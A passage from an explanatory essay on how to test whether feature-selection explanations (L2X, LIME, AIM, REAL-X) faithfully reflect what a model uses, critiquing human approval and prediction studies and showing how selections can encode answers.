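The rankings do provide some indirect evidence about the three jointly trained methods. These methods' own predictors were about 75% accurate using selections that the radiologists found much less useful than REAL-X's. Either the predictors used something in the patches that the radiologists missed, or they got information from which patches were selected. The low evaluator scores on the same X-rays favour the second explanation. The radiologists' rankings support it only when combined with the predictors' accuracy, and on their own are little evidence about faithfulness.

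### Approval, performance and prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human approval as a test of faithfulness. They also reject studies that measure whether explanations help people do a task better, though such studies might seem more objective.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will tend to trust answers with sensible-looking words highlighted and doubt those with highlighted punctuation. The explanations are useful because they improve users' decisions, but every highlight misrepresents what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg note that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of this benefit.

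In a different kind of study, people predict the model's answer from the input and the explanation, without access to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a way to test explanations that can't make predictions by themselves. Unlike approval, these predictions can be checked against the model's actual output, so a neat mask counts against the method if it leads people to predict the wrong output. The test can include inputs the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right.

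Chen and colleagues ran a limited version with L2X. They showed crowd workers only the ten words that L2X had selected from each of 500 film reviews and asked whether the review was positive or negative. The workers' answers matched the model's for 84.4% of the reviews. In a second experiment, with a different model and a single selected sentence per review, the answers matched for 77.4%. Chen and colleagues say the ten words can help people understand the model's behaviour.

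The trouble is that the workers could have matched the model without understanding it. The model was right about 90% of the time, so anyone good at guessing the reviewer's opinion would usually agree with it. If a worker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and the worker identifies the true opinion with probability h, the two agree with probability

0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)

This equals 84.4% when h is 93%, so a worker who knew nothing about the model but identified the reviewer's opinion 93% of the time would have produced the same result. Chen and colleagues also left out reviews that workers called neutral, and didn't test randomly chosen words for comparison.

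*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) compares L2X with LIME and with AIM, the method the paper introduces. Thirty university students judged 50 film reviews from ten selected words each:

| Method | Correct answers | Neutral or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1% | 8.4% |
| LIME | 84.1% | 19.2% |
| L2X | 83.0% | 12.2% |

LIME's two figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must leave out the neutral answers. If a neutral answer counts as a failure, accuracy falls to about 83% for AIM, 73% for L2X and 68% for LIME, and L2X overtakes LIME. The study also used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so the model's answer always matched the true answer. The results therefore can't show whether the students learned anything about the model beyond what the reviewer thought.

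Prediction encoding could score well even in a study that included the model's mistakes. In the word-count attack on EVAL-X, for example, people would accurately predict the model's answer from a word like "tedious", whether or not the model used it. They would more easily expose a code based on position, because someone shown one black pixel from the corner of an image can't tell that it stands for the digit 3.

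*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes a stricter design. In training, all participants see images with the model's predictions. One group also gets explanations, a second gets none, and a third gets explanations that contain no useful information. Participants then try to predict the model's outputs in a test where always naming the true class scores 50%. Comparing the groups shows whether the content of the explanations helped people beyond what they learned from the predictions alone.

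If the test images come without explanations, this design also removes most of the benefit of encoding, because a mask that only gives away the answer for one image doesn't help people predict the model's output on the next. If a mask shows that the model relies on snow, however, people can predict that it will call a husky in the snow a polar bear. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because the model may rely on fine textures that people can't see or describe. In that case, even a perfectly faithful mask wouldn't help them predict what the model does.
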